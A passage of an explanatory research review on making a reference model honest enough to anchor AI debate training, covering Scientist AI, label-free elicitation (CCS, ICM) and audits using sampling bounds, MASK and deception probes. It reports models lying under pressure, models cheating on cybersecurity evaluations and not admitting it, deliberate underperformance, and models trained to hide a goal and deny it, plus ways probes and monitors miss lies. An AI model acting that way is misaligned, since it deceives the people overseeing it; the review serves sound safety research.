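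More encouragingly, the profit-trained model's preference for the cheapest crew fell from 92% to 46% in the same experiment when 2% of examples favoured the charter. A few hundred demonstrations in which the truth differs from what an evaluator would expect, such as code with planted bugs, might therefore improve a reference's honesty more than millions of tokens about the value of honesty.

Baines and colleagues also tested whether a model would follow rules that were covered in its training documents but not in its fine-tuning examples. Every fine-tuning example now favoured the charter, but the examples demonstrated only five of its seven rules. Training on documents about the other two increased how often GLM-4.5-Air followed them from 19% to 53%. The gain was smaller when the documents described the rules without showing anyone following them. This is discouraging for questions nobody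 can answer, because nobody can write an example of the right answer. The researchers caution that their methods may differ from those of leading AI companies.

### Recording what people say as claims

Bengio and colleagues, several of them from LawZero, a non-profit that Bengio founded, propose a more thorough change to the data. Their system, Scientist AI, never learns to continue ordinary text. It works as follows:

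1. A conversion program rewrites ordinary text as records of who said what, with the source and date. One of their examples records that the Flat Earth Society's website stated in 2025 that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward. The record is true even though the claim is false.
2. The program keeps plain factual form for direct measurements, the results of computations and proven statements. Hypotheses also take this form, but the data does not say whether they are true.
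3. A predictor learns to give the probability of one statement given others. For every record that a source claimed X, a second component called the Explainer proposes statements that might explain the record, and these must include "X is true". Training adjusts the predictor's probabilities for such statements so that together they account for the data.
4. When somebody asks a question in factual form, the system returns a probability. It gives no answer if it predicts that answering would raise the risk of a specified harm too much.

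The compound and the two enzymes can show what this is meant to achieve. Suppose the compound blocks either A or B, and similar compounds suggest a 10% chance that it is A. Reviewers reason from similar compounds too, so a review is fairly likely to name B whatever the truth is: 90% likely if B is right, and 60% if A is right. A certain laboratory result is 80% likely if the compound blocks A and 5% likely if it blocks B. An ideal predictor would update as follows:

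| New record | Form | Probability that the compound blocks A |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 10% |
| A review claimed that it blocks B | Claim | 6.9% |
| A second review repeated the first one's claim | Claim | 6.9% |
| A laboratory measured the result | Fact | 54% |
| A second laboratory independently measured the same result | Fact | 95% |

The second review adds no evidence because its author only copied the first. A model that imitates text would still have had "blocks B" twice in its training data and might well repeat the claim.

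The predictor can also predict what the next reviewer will write. If the reviewers have not heard about the measurements, the chance that the next one names B is still over 60%. An ordinary pretrained model offers only this kind of prediction.

### What the proposal guarantees

Scientist AI is still a design, and Bengio and colleagues specify what its first step, the conversion program, must do but not how to build it. Hard cases will be common, because even a table of measurements in a journal is also a claim by its authors that they made those measurements, and they may have made a mistake or invented them. Treating such tables as fact would let errors into the data the predictor trusts most, but treating them as claims would leave it few facts to learn from. Bengio and colleagues would treat most doubtful cases as claims and accept the added uncertainty.

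The accuracy guarantees are relative to an ideal Bayesian reasoner, which may itself be wrong. Bengio and colleagues assume, rather than prove, that the trained predictor comes close to this ideal on the questions people ask it. Under that assumption, they show that with enough computation the predictor will rarely be very confident where the ideal reasoner is not.

Their main safety theorem is about harm. It groups all possible predictors by how far they are from the ideal, and states that

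$$\Pr(\text{training produces a dangerous predictor})\le C_{\text{bad}}\,R_{\text{shell}}.$$

$R_{\text{shell}}$ is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training, and $C_{\text{bad}}$ is the most that training can multiply that share. If $R_{\text{shell}}$ were one in a billion and $C_{\text{bad}}$ were 1,000, the probability of ending up with a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million. In practice, nobody can calculate either number directly. Bengio and colleagues argue that both are small because serious harm requires many coordinated errors, and training never rewards a predictor for the effects of its answers.

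That argument does not apply to single lies. Bengio and colleagues imagine a harm that takes 10,000 separate errors, each with a probability of 1 in 100. If the errors are independent, the probability that all of them occur is 1 in $10^{20{,}000}$. But misleading a judge may take only one error, so a lie rate of 1 in 100 is far too high for a reference.

### From a predictor to a debater

A KL penalty needs a reference that assigns a probability to each text the model could produce, but Scientist AI estimates the probability that a statement is true. Bengio and colleagues argue that ordinary text prediction could in principle be recovered from their system. But the recovered model would predict what people write, so anchoring to it would bring back the imitation that Scientist AI's format was meant to avoid.

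A developer could instead use the predictor to penalise individual claims. If $Q(c)$ is the predictor's probability that a claim $c$ is true, the debater could lose $\lambda\ln(1/Q(c))$ of its reward for making it, where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. After the two measurements in the table, the penalty would be $0.05\lambda$ for claiming that the compound blocks A and $3.0\lambda$ for claiming that it blocks B.

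This would address a weakness in ordinary references, which take a debater's earlier sentences as context and so assign later lies a higher probability. Scientist AI would record those sentences as the debater's claims. If the debater invented three laboratory results, they would then do little to make a false conclusion look true, and each would incur its own penalty.

The scheme has problems of its own, and Bengio and colleagues do not propose it. It would allow true but misleading claims, and it would penalise correct claims that the predictor doubted. More seriously, training would push the debater to search for falsehoods that the predictor rates as likely. Bengio and colleagues' guarantees do not cover deliberately adversarial questions.

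### Whether the format rules out an evaluation simulator

Friedl and colleagues say their results also apply to systems that are not agents, such as Scientist AI. One of those results is that even perfect feedback cannot guarantee honesty if the training method is indifferent between reporting the truth and simulating the evaluator. The new data format weakens the case for applying this result to Scientist AI, for two reasons.

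Scientist AI learns what people said without assuming it is true, which removes many of the mistakes that a model could learn to copy. When a pharmacist wrongly writes that two drugs are safe together, ordinary fine-tuning treats her answer as correct, while Scientist AI learns only that she wrote it, which is true.

The format also favors the truth during training. Bengio and colleagues expect "X is true" to become the best explanation of the data because a single fact can account for measurements, translations and many people's statements. A predictor that gave the phrase another meaning would need extra complexity to fit the same evidence.

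This argument is convincing for facts that leave many traces. It is weaker for shared mistakes, because "most experts believe X" explains what people say in many places and languages better than the truth does. Only statements that somebody established by measurement, computation or proof directly support factual form. For those statements, "X is true" and "a competent person would accept X" nearly always agree, so a predictor could learn the second meaning and apply it everywhere else.

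The ideal reasoner's starting assumptions and data fix a single answer to every question, so it is not indifferent. A real training run only approximates this reasoner, and developers do not yet know which meaning the run would favour. That ignorance is enough for the theorem to apply under Friedl and colleagues' definition. Bengio and colleagues themselves describe eliciting latent knowledge as only partly solved, since a network could hold beliefs it never expresses in words.

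Experiments could reduce this uncertainty. Bengio and colleagues leave them to future work, but suggest comparing a model's answers to factual questions with its answers about what people claim. They would train Scientist AI from scratch, though they think fine-tuning an existing language model on converted data could provide useful evidence sooner. The most informative questions would be those that most experts got wrong even though measurements in the training data pointed to the right answer. If the model gave the experts' answer even when asked what is true, it would probably have learned "true" to mean "widely accepted".

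## Drawing out what a model knows without labels

Filtering data for truth and writing honest demonstrations both require someone who can tell true statements from false ones. Label-free elicitation tries to avoid this requirement by relying on the idea that a model's beliefs should be consistent. For example, a model that believes a compound is toxic should also reject the claim that the compound is harmless. A developer can therefore search for a consistent way to label statements true or false, then fine-tune the reference model on those labels.

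Such labels could cover questions that nobody can answer. They should also agree with the model's own beliefs, so the model would not learn to repeat answers it thinks are wrong, as it might from the pharmacist's demonstrations. But labels can be coherent without being accurate.

### A statement and its negation

Much of the later work responds to contrast-consistent search (CCS), which Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. CCS turns each yes-or-no question into two texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", and records the model's internal activity on each. The most obvious difference between the two recordings comes from the final word. To remove this difference, CCS subtracts the average "Yes" recording from every "Yes" recording, and does the same for "No".

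It then trains a probe to turn each recording into a probability that the text is true. Call these $p^+$ for the "Yes" text and $p^-$ for the "No" text. Training makes the following loss as small as possible, averaged over all the questions:

$$\big[p^+-(1-p^-)\big]^2+\min\{p^+,p^-\}^2.$$

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to one. The second is small when at least one of them is near zero, which stops the probe from assigning a probability of 0.5 to everything.

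| $p^+$ | $p^-$ | First term | Second term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |

The first two rows give opposite answers and have the same loss. CCS can therefore sort statements into two groups, but it doesn't determine which group is the true one. Burns and colleagues scored both possibilities and reported the better score. They note that conjunctions could in principle identify the true group without labels. Joining a statement from each group with "and" always makes a false statement, so the group CCS puts it in should be the false one.

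Across ten sets of questions, CCS was right 71.2% of the time on average. Asking the models directly, with a correction for any bias towards one answer, gave 67.2%, and probes trained on true labels gave 83.7%. In another test, Burns and colleagues put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt. This had little effect on most models, but UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. The accuracy of CCS on the same model went from 82.1% to 83.8%, which suggests that CCS can recover an answer that the model encodes but doesn't output.

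### Other features that pass the same test

The case for CCS assumes that few features other than truth are consistent in this way. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, prove that any yes-or-no feature of the questions can be consistent in the same way. For example, a probe could set $p^+=1$ and $p^-=0$ for every question with an even number of letters, and the reverse for every other question. Both terms of the loss would then be exactly zero. The proof does not imply that CCS will find such a probe, or that a simple probe could represent the feature. But if CCS does find the truth, the loss doesn't explain why it found truth rather than another such feature.

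Farquhar and colleagues showed that label-free methods can pick up distractions of this kind in practice. They asked Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, whether film reviews were positive, and added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. CCS and two simpler label-free methods then did no better than chance at classifying the reviews. The simpler methods sorted the prompts by the added word instead, and so did many of the CCS probes, which differed only in their random starting values. Probes trained on true labels still worked well, so the model still represented whether a review was positive.

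A more realistic version added a character called Alice, whose opinion of each review was random. The label-free methods predicted Alice's opinion rather than whether the review was positive or negative. In a subtler test, the prompt showed Alice giving wrong answers about companies because she dislikes capitalism, and the probes had to classify new texts she had not commented on. Almost half of the CCS probes gave the answer she would have given, but the other methods mostly did not.

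Farquhar and colleagues expect better consistency tests to have the same problem, because a simulated character's beliefs can be as consistent as the model's own. Their experiments don't quite establish that the probes found Alice's beliefs because, as they point out, a probe in the first Alice test might only have detected whether the word "positive" or "negative" appeared twice. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) tries to repair CCS by grouping similar recordings and normalising each group separately. This should remove some distractions, but only those that show up as groupings, and a belief that most people share might not.

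### Labels that predict one another

A newer method, internal coherence maximisation (ICM), looks for coherence across a whole set of questions. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) give a labelled set $D$ the score

$$U(D)=\alpha\sum_i\ln P\big(y_i\mid x_i,\ \text{all the other labelled examples}\big)-I(D).$$

Here $P$ is the probability that the pretrained model assigns to label $y_i$ for example $x_i$ after reading the other examples with their labels. The sum is high when every label is easy to guess from the rest, which Wen and colleagues call *mutual predictability*. $I(D)$ counts contradictions, such as two different answers to the same arithmetic problem both labelled correct, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two terms. Without $I(D)$, labelling every example true could score well.

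Trying every possible labelling would take far too long, so ICM searches step by step:

1. It gives random labels to a few examples, typically eight.
2. It picks another example and gives it the label that the model finds most likely given the current ones.
3. If this creates a contradiction, it relabels the conflicting pair in whichever consistent way scores best.
4. It keeps the change if the score rises. If the score falls by $\Delta$, it still keeps the change with probability $e^{-\Delta/T}$, where the "temperature" $T$ starts at 10 and declines.

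Early on, the search keeps 61% of changes that lower the score by 5. After 2,000 steps, it keeps about 1% of them. Keeping more of these changes early lets the search move away from bad starting labels. Even when all the initial labels were wrong, the final accuracy fell only moderately.

Wen and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama models on the resulting labels and compared them with models trained on other labels:

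| Task | ICM labels | Comparison labels | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this solution to a school mathematics problem correct? | 77.0% | 78.1% (correct labels) | 67.0% |
| Is this TruthfulQA answer true? | 90.9% | 92.0% (correct labels) | 63.0% |
| Which reply is more helpful and harmless? | 68.0% | 65.5% (one person's labels) | 53.0% |
| Which blog post did a man write? | 79.7% | 80.5% (correct labels) | not reported |

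Wen and colleagues write that they were sceptical of these results at first. One of them reproduced the findings independently with different code and a different model. Equally accurate labels with randomly placed errors worked much less well than ICM's labels, apparently because ICM's labels fit the model's own understanding of the task. This matters for honesty because Li and colleagues' confession experiments failed when the training labels contradicted what the model believed.

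Wen and colleagues also tested ICM at a commercial scale. They used it to label 5,000 pairs of replies, trained a reward model on those labels, and used the reward model to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. The assistant scored about as well overall as one trained with human labels, doing better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and code, but another Claude model did the scoring. When the reward models were tested directly, the one trained on 5,000 human labels was more accurate on average than the one trained on ICM's labels.

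The clearest negative result for ICM came from a made-up preference for poems that mention the sun. When the prompt asked only which of two poems was better, ICM did no better than guessing, because the model's concept of a good poem doesn't favour mentions of the sun. ICM can only find a concept that the model already has and that the task evokes.

### Two coherent labellings of the same claims

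Truth is a concept that a good pretrained model probably has. So is what people believe, and both can give coherent labels. Suppose a model has to label six claims, and that it initially thinks the labels are equally likely to follow the truth or the beliefs of a typical rater. Under either rule, it expects 95% of the labels to fit. The table gives each labelling's mutual predictability:

| Claim | What is true | What the rater believes | A mixture |
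|---|---|---|---|
| The Sun is a star | True | True | True |
| Copper conducts electricity | True | True | True |
| Gold floats on water | False | False | False |
| Bats are blind | False | True | False |
| Goldfish forget everything within seconds | False | True | False |
| Sharks existed before trees | True | False | False |
| **Mutual predictability** | −0.32 | −0.32 | −4.5 |

The mixture scores badly because the labels on bats and goldfish fit one rule and the label on sharks fits the other. The two labellings that each follow a single rule throughout get the same score. Adding negations does not break the tie, because a rater who believes bats are blind will reject the claim that they are not. CCS could also return either of these labellings with zero loss.

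On questions that people get wrong, the rater's labels may even score higher than the true ones. Suppose the model can predict the rater's opinion 98% of the time and the truth only 90% of the time, because its training data is full of opinions on the subject. On 1,000 claims, the rater's labels score about −20 and the true ones about −105. More unlabelled claims would widen the gap. A reference model fine-tuned on the higher-scoring labels would be an evaluation simulator, even though nobody had rewarded it for agreeing with an evaluator.

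Fixing a few well-chosen labels could change the outcome. If the developer knows that sharks came first and fixes that label, the rater's labelling of the six claims becomes a mixture of the two rules and its score drops to −4.5. Fixing the label on copper changes nothing, because both rules agree about it. In the example with 1,000 claims, the developer would have to fix about 22 labels that the rater gets wrong before the true labelling won. Somebody would have to have settled each of those questions already, so a third rule, such as "what a well-informed expert accepts", might fit them equally well.

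A developer can also change how the prompt describes the raters. If it describes them as Victorian schoolchildren, the labels should change only if they follow the raters' beliefs rather than the truth. This test could expose a character like Alice, but not a consensus that the model applies whatever the prompt says. Measurements are better evidence. If "the compound is toxic" and "cells treated with it die" must have the same label, and a laboratory has seen the cells die, then raters who thought the compound was safe have both labels wrong, even if their opinions are consistent.

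ICM's 90.9% on TruthfulQA is some evidence that the method can favor the truth over popular belief. But experts corrected the misconceptions in that benchmark long ago, and the corrections are all over the web, so the result doesn't show whether ICM favors the truth or what experts accept.

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (Qiu, Ismail et al., 2026) offers a theory of which labelling a search for coherence selects. It measures the coherence of a set of answers by the probability a model gives the whole set, with each answer conditioned on the earlier ones. A set with a high probability has a short description, so searching for coherence amounts to preferring simple explanations, with the pretrained model defining what counts as simple. The paper proves that, among methods of this type, this preference gives the best guarantee on worst-case accuracy when the model closely approximates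 the process that generates the correct answers. Pretraining therefore provides the supervision that seems to be missing. If the pretrained model represents opinion better than fact, the theory gives no reason to expect the selected answers to be true.

Qiu and colleagues also describe debate as an exact case of coherence optimisation, and ICM as a close relative. If they are right, a reference made with ICM may have the same blind spots as the debate it is supposed to keep honest, because both rely on the same pretrained model to measure coherence.

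### Harder tests in 2026

Two groups with several members in common have since examined these methods more closely. *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques* (Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, 2026) compared simpler label-free methods with correct labels on the tasks used to test ICM. In one of these methods, bootstrapping, the model labels examples, then labels them again with its earlier labels in the prompt. Bootstrapping produced labels about as accurate as ICM's with much less compute, so ICM's elaborate search may not be necessary.

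Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, then tested bootstrapping, CCS and several other methods on data with added distractions. In one test, each mathematics problem included a character who agreed with one of the two solutions, chosen at random. Most methods lost more than ten percentage points of accuracy. Most lost less than five points with extra punctuation and less than two with a change of tense, so the loss seems to depend on how prominent the distraction is to the model.

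The closest real-world equivalent of the toy case used politicians' statements with two unrelated labels, factual accuracy and political leaning. Even when the prompt asked about accuracy, nearly every method produced labels that matched political leaning better than accuracy. Only some combinations of many probes avoided this.

A reference model also has to recognise when it has no answer. Canavan and colleagues mixed the mathematics with political value judgements, which have no correct label. Some methods ranked the mathematical solutions well, but none was much more confident about the mathematics than about the politics. Fine-tuning on labels from these methods could teach a model to make firm claims where it has no settled belief.

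Adding correct labels from an easy task (comparing the sizes of numbers) sometimes helped, and so did combining many probes, but neither helped reliably. Canavan and colleagues did not test ICM or any method that fine-tunes the model, and they describe some of their data as unrealistic. Their results are therefore better evidence against relying on the benchmark scores than against ICM.

### Models trained to be wrong for one speaker

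All of these tests leave some doubt about what the model knows. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) reduced that doubt by training models to make specific errors. They fine-tuned eight models on each of twelve tasks to answer correctly when the prompt mentioned Alice and to make a systematic mistake when it mentioned Bob. In the addition task, for example, Bob accepts sums whose first digit is one too high, such as 12 + 34 = 56. The same model gives both answers, so a good method should recover Alice's answer even when the prompt mentions Bob.

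The most demanding test trained probes on Alice's easy questions and applied them to Bob's hard ones. Mallen and colleagues scored each probe on a scale from 0%, for a probe that follows Bob's errors, to 100%, for one that follows the truth. The best probe trained with labels scored 75%, and CCS scored 54%. CCS rarely switched to Bob's answers when he appeared, which is what a developer would want.

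But when the researchers trained CCS on all the questions, including hard ones and Bob's, it recovered only 15% of the gap. The main reason for avoiding labels was to train on questions that people can't label. Wording also mattered. For Mistral 7B, CCS trained on easy questions recovered 67% of the gap when every question had the same format and nothing when the formats varied. Adding a standard closing question raised that to 52%.

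Bob's errors are also an easy case in some ways, because a single word triggers them and light fine-tuning leaves most of the model's knowledge untouched. Cooney found that lies a model has learned in training can be much harder to detect from its internal activity. Neither experiment included a model trying to defeat the method, and Canavan and colleagues also leave that threat for later work.

### What the reference would inherit

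ICM produces a model that labels statements, but a KL penalty requires a reference model that writes speeches. Wen and colleagues used reinforcement learning to get from a labeling model to one that generates text, but that would train the reference to produce what a scorer rewards. A developer could instead sample answers from the pretrained model, keep the ones the ICM-trained classifier labels true, and fine-tune on those.

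If half of the sampled answers are true and the classifier correctly judges 91% of both true and false answers, roughly as on TruthfulQA, then 9% of the answers it keeps are false. If the reference gave false answers at that rate on every question despite knowing the correct ones, an extra reward for lying equal to the penalty strength would raise its lie rate to 21%, and a reward ten times the penalty strength would raise it above 99.9%. Many of the errors may be sincere mistakes or be concentrated in a few questions, in which case they would do less harm. But a method that matches correct labels on a benchmark can still fall far short of what anchoring requires.

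The reference model would avoid the careless mistakes of human demonstrators, but it would keep the pretrained model's sincere errors and any popular misconceptions that were easier to predict than the truth. It could also still simulate a liar in a heated debate, because labelling isolated claims doesn't train it to stay honest under attack.

The blog-post experiment is the most encouraging evidence for questions that people can't check. Five people judging which of two posts a man had written were right 60% of the time, while ICM reached almost 80%, so human ability did not limit it. But the model had presumably read many posts whose authors mentioned their sex, so its training data contained the answers to similar questions. The question about the untested compound is different, because no chemist has described the pattern that gives the answer.

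Success on recently settled questions that most experts got wrong would be much better evidence for ICM than another score on TruthfulQA. Canavan and colleagues warn that without such a test, a failure may go unnoticed until it does serious damage, because the labels look coherent whether or not the method fails.

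## Auditing a candidate reference before training against it

A reference made by any of these methods may be less honest than intended. Before training against it, a developer needs an audit showing that its lie rate is below the level the penalty can tolerate, on the game's own questions and in each of the game's roles. With a weak penalty, that level can be as low as 4.6 lies in ten million answers, far below what most honesty tests can measure.

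### How many clean answers are enough

The simplest test is to draw answers from the candidate and count the lies. If it lies with probability $p$, the chance of seeing no lies in $n$ independent answers is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05,\qquad\text{so}\qquad p\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

A thousand answers without a lie therefore show only that the lie rate is probably below 0.3%. The table gives the number of clean answers needed to keep the trained model's lie rate under 1%:

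| $D/\beta$ | Lie rate the penalty can tolerate | Clean answers needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.37% | 810 |
| 5 | 6.8 in 100,000 | 44,000 |
| 10 | 4.6 in ten million | 6.5 million |
| 20 | 2.1 in 100 billion | 144 billion |

One lie in the sample raises the bound to about $4.7/n$, so the tester would need about 10.3 million answers in the third row.

These figures assume that the tester recognises every lie and never flags an honest answer. In their DolusChat experiments, Cundy and Gleave used GPT-4o to count deceptive replies, and it agreed with human labels 91% of the time. That was accurate enough to compare lie rates of 10% and 90%. But if a judge model wrongly flags 1% of honest answers, it will raise 65,000 false alarms in 6.5 million answers, while a candidate whose lie rate is exactly at the tolerance will have told about three lies.

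The choice of questions matters as much as the number of answers. A tester who draws 6,500 answers to each of 1,000 questions learns a lot about those questions but much less about the rest. By the same bound, the candidate could still lie routinely on up to 0.3% of the game's questions.

### Scoring answers directly

A developer who can see the candidate's probabilities doesn't have to wait for a rare answer to appear. A language model gives each token a probability based on the text before it, and the log-probability of a whole answer is the sum

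$$\ln\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)=\sum_t \ln\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}).$$

One pass through the model gives every term. The tester can write a true answer and a false one, matching them as closely as possible in length and wording, and compute the gap between them:

$$g=\ln\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{\text{true}}\mid x)-\ln\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{\text{false}}\mid x).$$

Let $g$ be the gap between the reference's log-probabilities for the true and false answers, and let $D$ be the extra reward the false answer earns. By the formula for the penalised optimum, the false answer becomes more likely than the true one when $D$ exceeds $\beta g$. To keep the false answer below 1% of their combined probability, $g$ must be at least $D/\beta+4.6$ nats. If $D/\beta$ is 10, that is 14.6 nats, so the false answer must be about two million times less likely than the true one under the reference. Two forward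 passes, one per answer, can measure this gap, while sampling would need millions of answers to detect it. DolusChat's paired replies could serve as a first test set, though they are easier than the questions in an oversight game.

The same method works on a long false speech when applied to each sentence in turn. If the early sentences are unlikely under the candidate but the later ones are not, the candidate has probably started simulating a liar, and the total penalty for lying will be small.

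A low score for a false answer is only limited reassurance because it applies to one exact wording. If the candidate spreads the same false claim evenly over 1,000 wordings, each one scores 6.9 nats below the claim as a whole. Wording the false answer like the true one corrects for part of this. Lies missing from the tester's list are a more serious problem, because training rewards whatever persuades the judge, which might be an invented measurement that the tester never thought of. The probabilities of the listed lies add up to no more than the total lie rate, so a high sum is enough to reject a candidate, but a low sum doesn't show that the candidate is honest.

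Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, faced the same choice when they measured how likely models were to give instructions for making dangerous substances. They could compute the probability of a fixed harmful sentence in one pass, but this might differ from the probability that the model would give useful instructions in any form. Scoring only a key word took just as little compute and gave higher probabilities, but it assumed that the model had been given the beginning of the answer. Repeated sampling came closest to measuring what they wanted to know, but it took the most compute.

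A tester can also generate the lies automatically. Suppose a copy of the candidate, prompted to lie, produces speeches with distribution $L$. The candidate's own probability of lying under the game's prompt is

$$p=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim L}\left[\mathbf{1}\{y\text{ is a lie}\}\,\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}{L(y\mid x)}\right],$$

as long as the lying copy can produce every lie that the candidate can. The fraction corrects for how much more often the copy tells each lie. This finds many lies that a person would not think to write, but the estimate can be far too low if the copy rarely tells the lie that the candidate favours.

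### Forecasting the worst questions

An audit covers fewer questions than the game will, so the worst question in the game is probably worse than any in the audit. Jones and colleagues found a way to estimate how much worse. For each query, they measured the probability that a model would show some unwanted behaviour. The highest of these probabilities, $p$, grew with the number of queries, and each tenfold increase in queries multiplied $-\ln p$ by roughly the same factor. They fitted this trend to the ten highest probabilities in a small test and extended it to larger numbers of queries.

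The quantity $-\ln p$ is also the KL divergence of a model that always shows the behaviour, so the method can forecast how cheap the cheapest lie will be. In this invented example, a tester has measured the first two rows and forecasts the others:

| Questions | Highest probability of a lie | Divergence of always lying there | Lie rate there after training, at a ratio of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in a million | 13.8 nats | 2.2% |
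| 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 11.5 nats | 18% |
| 10,000 | 6.8 in 100,000 | 9.6 nats | 60% |
| 100,000 | 3.4 in 10,000 | 8.0 nats | 88% |

When Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about dangerous instructions were within a factor of ten of the true value. A factor of ten is 2.3 nats, so a developer should leave at least that much margin. The forecasts depend heavily on which ten queries happen to score highest, and assume later queries resemble earlier ones. That assumption may not hold in a debate, because the prompts include the opponent's speeches, which change as the opponent learns.

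### Telling lies from mistakes

When a candidate gives a false answer, the tester has to find out whether it was lying. *The MASK Benchmark* does this by comparing the model's belief with what it says under pressure. Each item contains a proposition, the correct answer, a neutral prompt that asks for the model's belief, and a prompt that gives it a reason to lie. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) reproduces an item in which the model plays a spokesperson for Boeing. An airline executive asks whether the company knew about software problems on the 737 MAX before the crashes and failed to deal with them promptly. If the model says no here but yes to the neutral prompt, it has lied. If it says no both times, the benchmark treats the answer as a sincere mistake.

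Scale Labs' 2025 paper *MASK* (Model Alignment between Statements and Knowledge) found that most of the leading models it tested did well on existing tests of truthfulness but often lied under pressure. So a high TruthfulQA score isn't good evidence that a candidate will be honest when it is trying to win.

A tester could adapt the method to a reference by keeping the neutral questions and replacing the pressure prompts with the game's own prompts. MASK counts answers that mislead by omission as evasions rather than lies. Such answers could win a debate, so the tester should report them separately.

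Asking a candidate about its own conduct is less reliable. Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute ran five leading models 475 times each on cybersecurity tasks, and all five cheated, for instance by looking up answers online. Stronger models did not cheat more than weaker ones. When asked afterwards, the models identified what they had done and called it wrong less than half the time. The institute doesn't think they were trying to deceive anyone, so their answers may not have been lies. Reading the models' reasoning didn't solve the problem either, because some wrote hardly any for the steps in question.

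### Probes for deception

A probe on internal activity might catch a lie that the model tells consistently. In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained such a probe on factual statements that a model made under two instructions, one to pretend to be honest and one to pretend to be deceptive. The statements were the same under both, and the researchers left out the last five tokens of each, so the probe had to rely on whatever the instruction had changed inside the model. They reported that it caught at least 96% of lies while flagging 1% of honest answers. Cooney found that the released code set the threshold using individual tokens instead of whole answers. Correcting this lowered the share of lies caught to 73.2%.

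Researchers usually score probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe rates a randomly chosen lie above a randomly chosen honest answer. Guessing gives 0.5. Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B, varying the pair of instructions, the factual statements, the tokens and the layer of the network. The instructions accounted for 70.6% of the variation in performance, and each of the other three for less than 3%. The researchers then wrote instructions for 16 kinds of deception, such as bluffing, concealment and lying under pressure, and tested the resulting probes on ten datasets:

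| Dataset | Standard instructions | Best of the 16 |
|---|---|---|
| A game of convincing another player | 0.984 | 0.985 |
| Deliberate underperformance | 0.518 | 0.657 |
| Known facts from MASK | 0.374 | 0.697 |
| Average of all ten | 0.689 | 0.797 |

The scores in the last column are biased upward, because the researchers picked the best probe for each dataset after seeing the results. The best single probe they could choose in advance averaged 0.721. In a fairer test on invented scenarios, the probe for the matching kind of deception beat the standard one in 12 of 16 cases.

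The standard probe did worse than guessing on MASK's known facts. On the Boeing question, it flagged the truthful answer as deceptive. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that it may classify honest answers as deceptive when the role calls for a lie. This is a particular worry for oversight games because a debater defending an assigned side is in a similar position to the spokesperson, so a probe like this might flag the debater's concessions and miss the claims it doesn't believe.

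Probes can also pick up wording. In *The Geometry of Lies*, Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) studied models that denied knowing the answers to hazardous questions. They compared 78 lies by Llama 3.3 70B with 112 honest denials, all worded "I do not know the answer." Their main probes used the difference between the model's average activity when it played deceptive characters and when it played honest ones. On these identical sentences, the probes had AUROCs of 0.71 to 0.72, no better than the best randomly chosen directions (0.733).

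They had more success measuring knowledge than deceptiveness. They gave the model 60 questions it could answer and 60 that nobody could, followed each with the same scripted denial, and took the difference in average activity between the two sets. The probe reached 0.793 on Llama and 0.840 on a Mistral model. It narrowly beat random directions on Qwen and did not beat them on Gemma, where there were only 34 lies to test. In an audit, this approach could help detect a reference that says "I don't know" when it does know. But when Al Zami and colleagues set thresholds that flagged 1% of honest answers in each dataset, none of the six detectors they compared caught half of the lies on any model.

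The best results so far come from Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*. They collected 163,016 transcripts and labelled each by whether the model contradicted something it knew, almost always from the transcript itself. Their largest probe combines information from many tokens and layers. After the model's answer, they add a question such as "Did you respond truthfully?" and compare the probe's scores for the replies "Yes" and "No".

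They tested this on eight models that had learned to pursue a hidden goal and deny it, seven of which came from Cooney's work. Cooney's two probes had a median AUROC of 0.75 on such models. The new probe scored between 0.904 and 0.997 on five of the eight, 0.81 and 0.83 on two that hid a belief about the user's gender, and 0.63 on one that deliberately failed at mathematics. It also separated the most clearly false answers on censored Chinese political topics from the most truthful ones, with an AUROC of at least 0.98 on all but the smallest model. This is encouraging for anyone considering a reference like the censored Qwen3 models. A developer might not need the probe, because the hidden-goal models' own probabilities for "Yes" and "No" separated lies from honest answers about as well.

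The researchers trained the eighth model to steer business customers towards a fictional company, Bird Labs, and to deny doing so. When the prompt described a business customer, the probe caught 94% of the false denials with 2% false alarms. When the prompt described a user on the free tier, the probe flagged only 2% of the same denials. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that a different persona was active for these users, one with no hidden goal to lie about. An audit that never brings out the lying persona will probably miss it, so testers should use the game's most competitive prompts as well as calm ones.

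Like a judge model, even a good probe would raise far too many false alarms to measure a very low lie rate on its own. Probes are more useful for deciding which answers people should read first.

### Planting lies to test the audit

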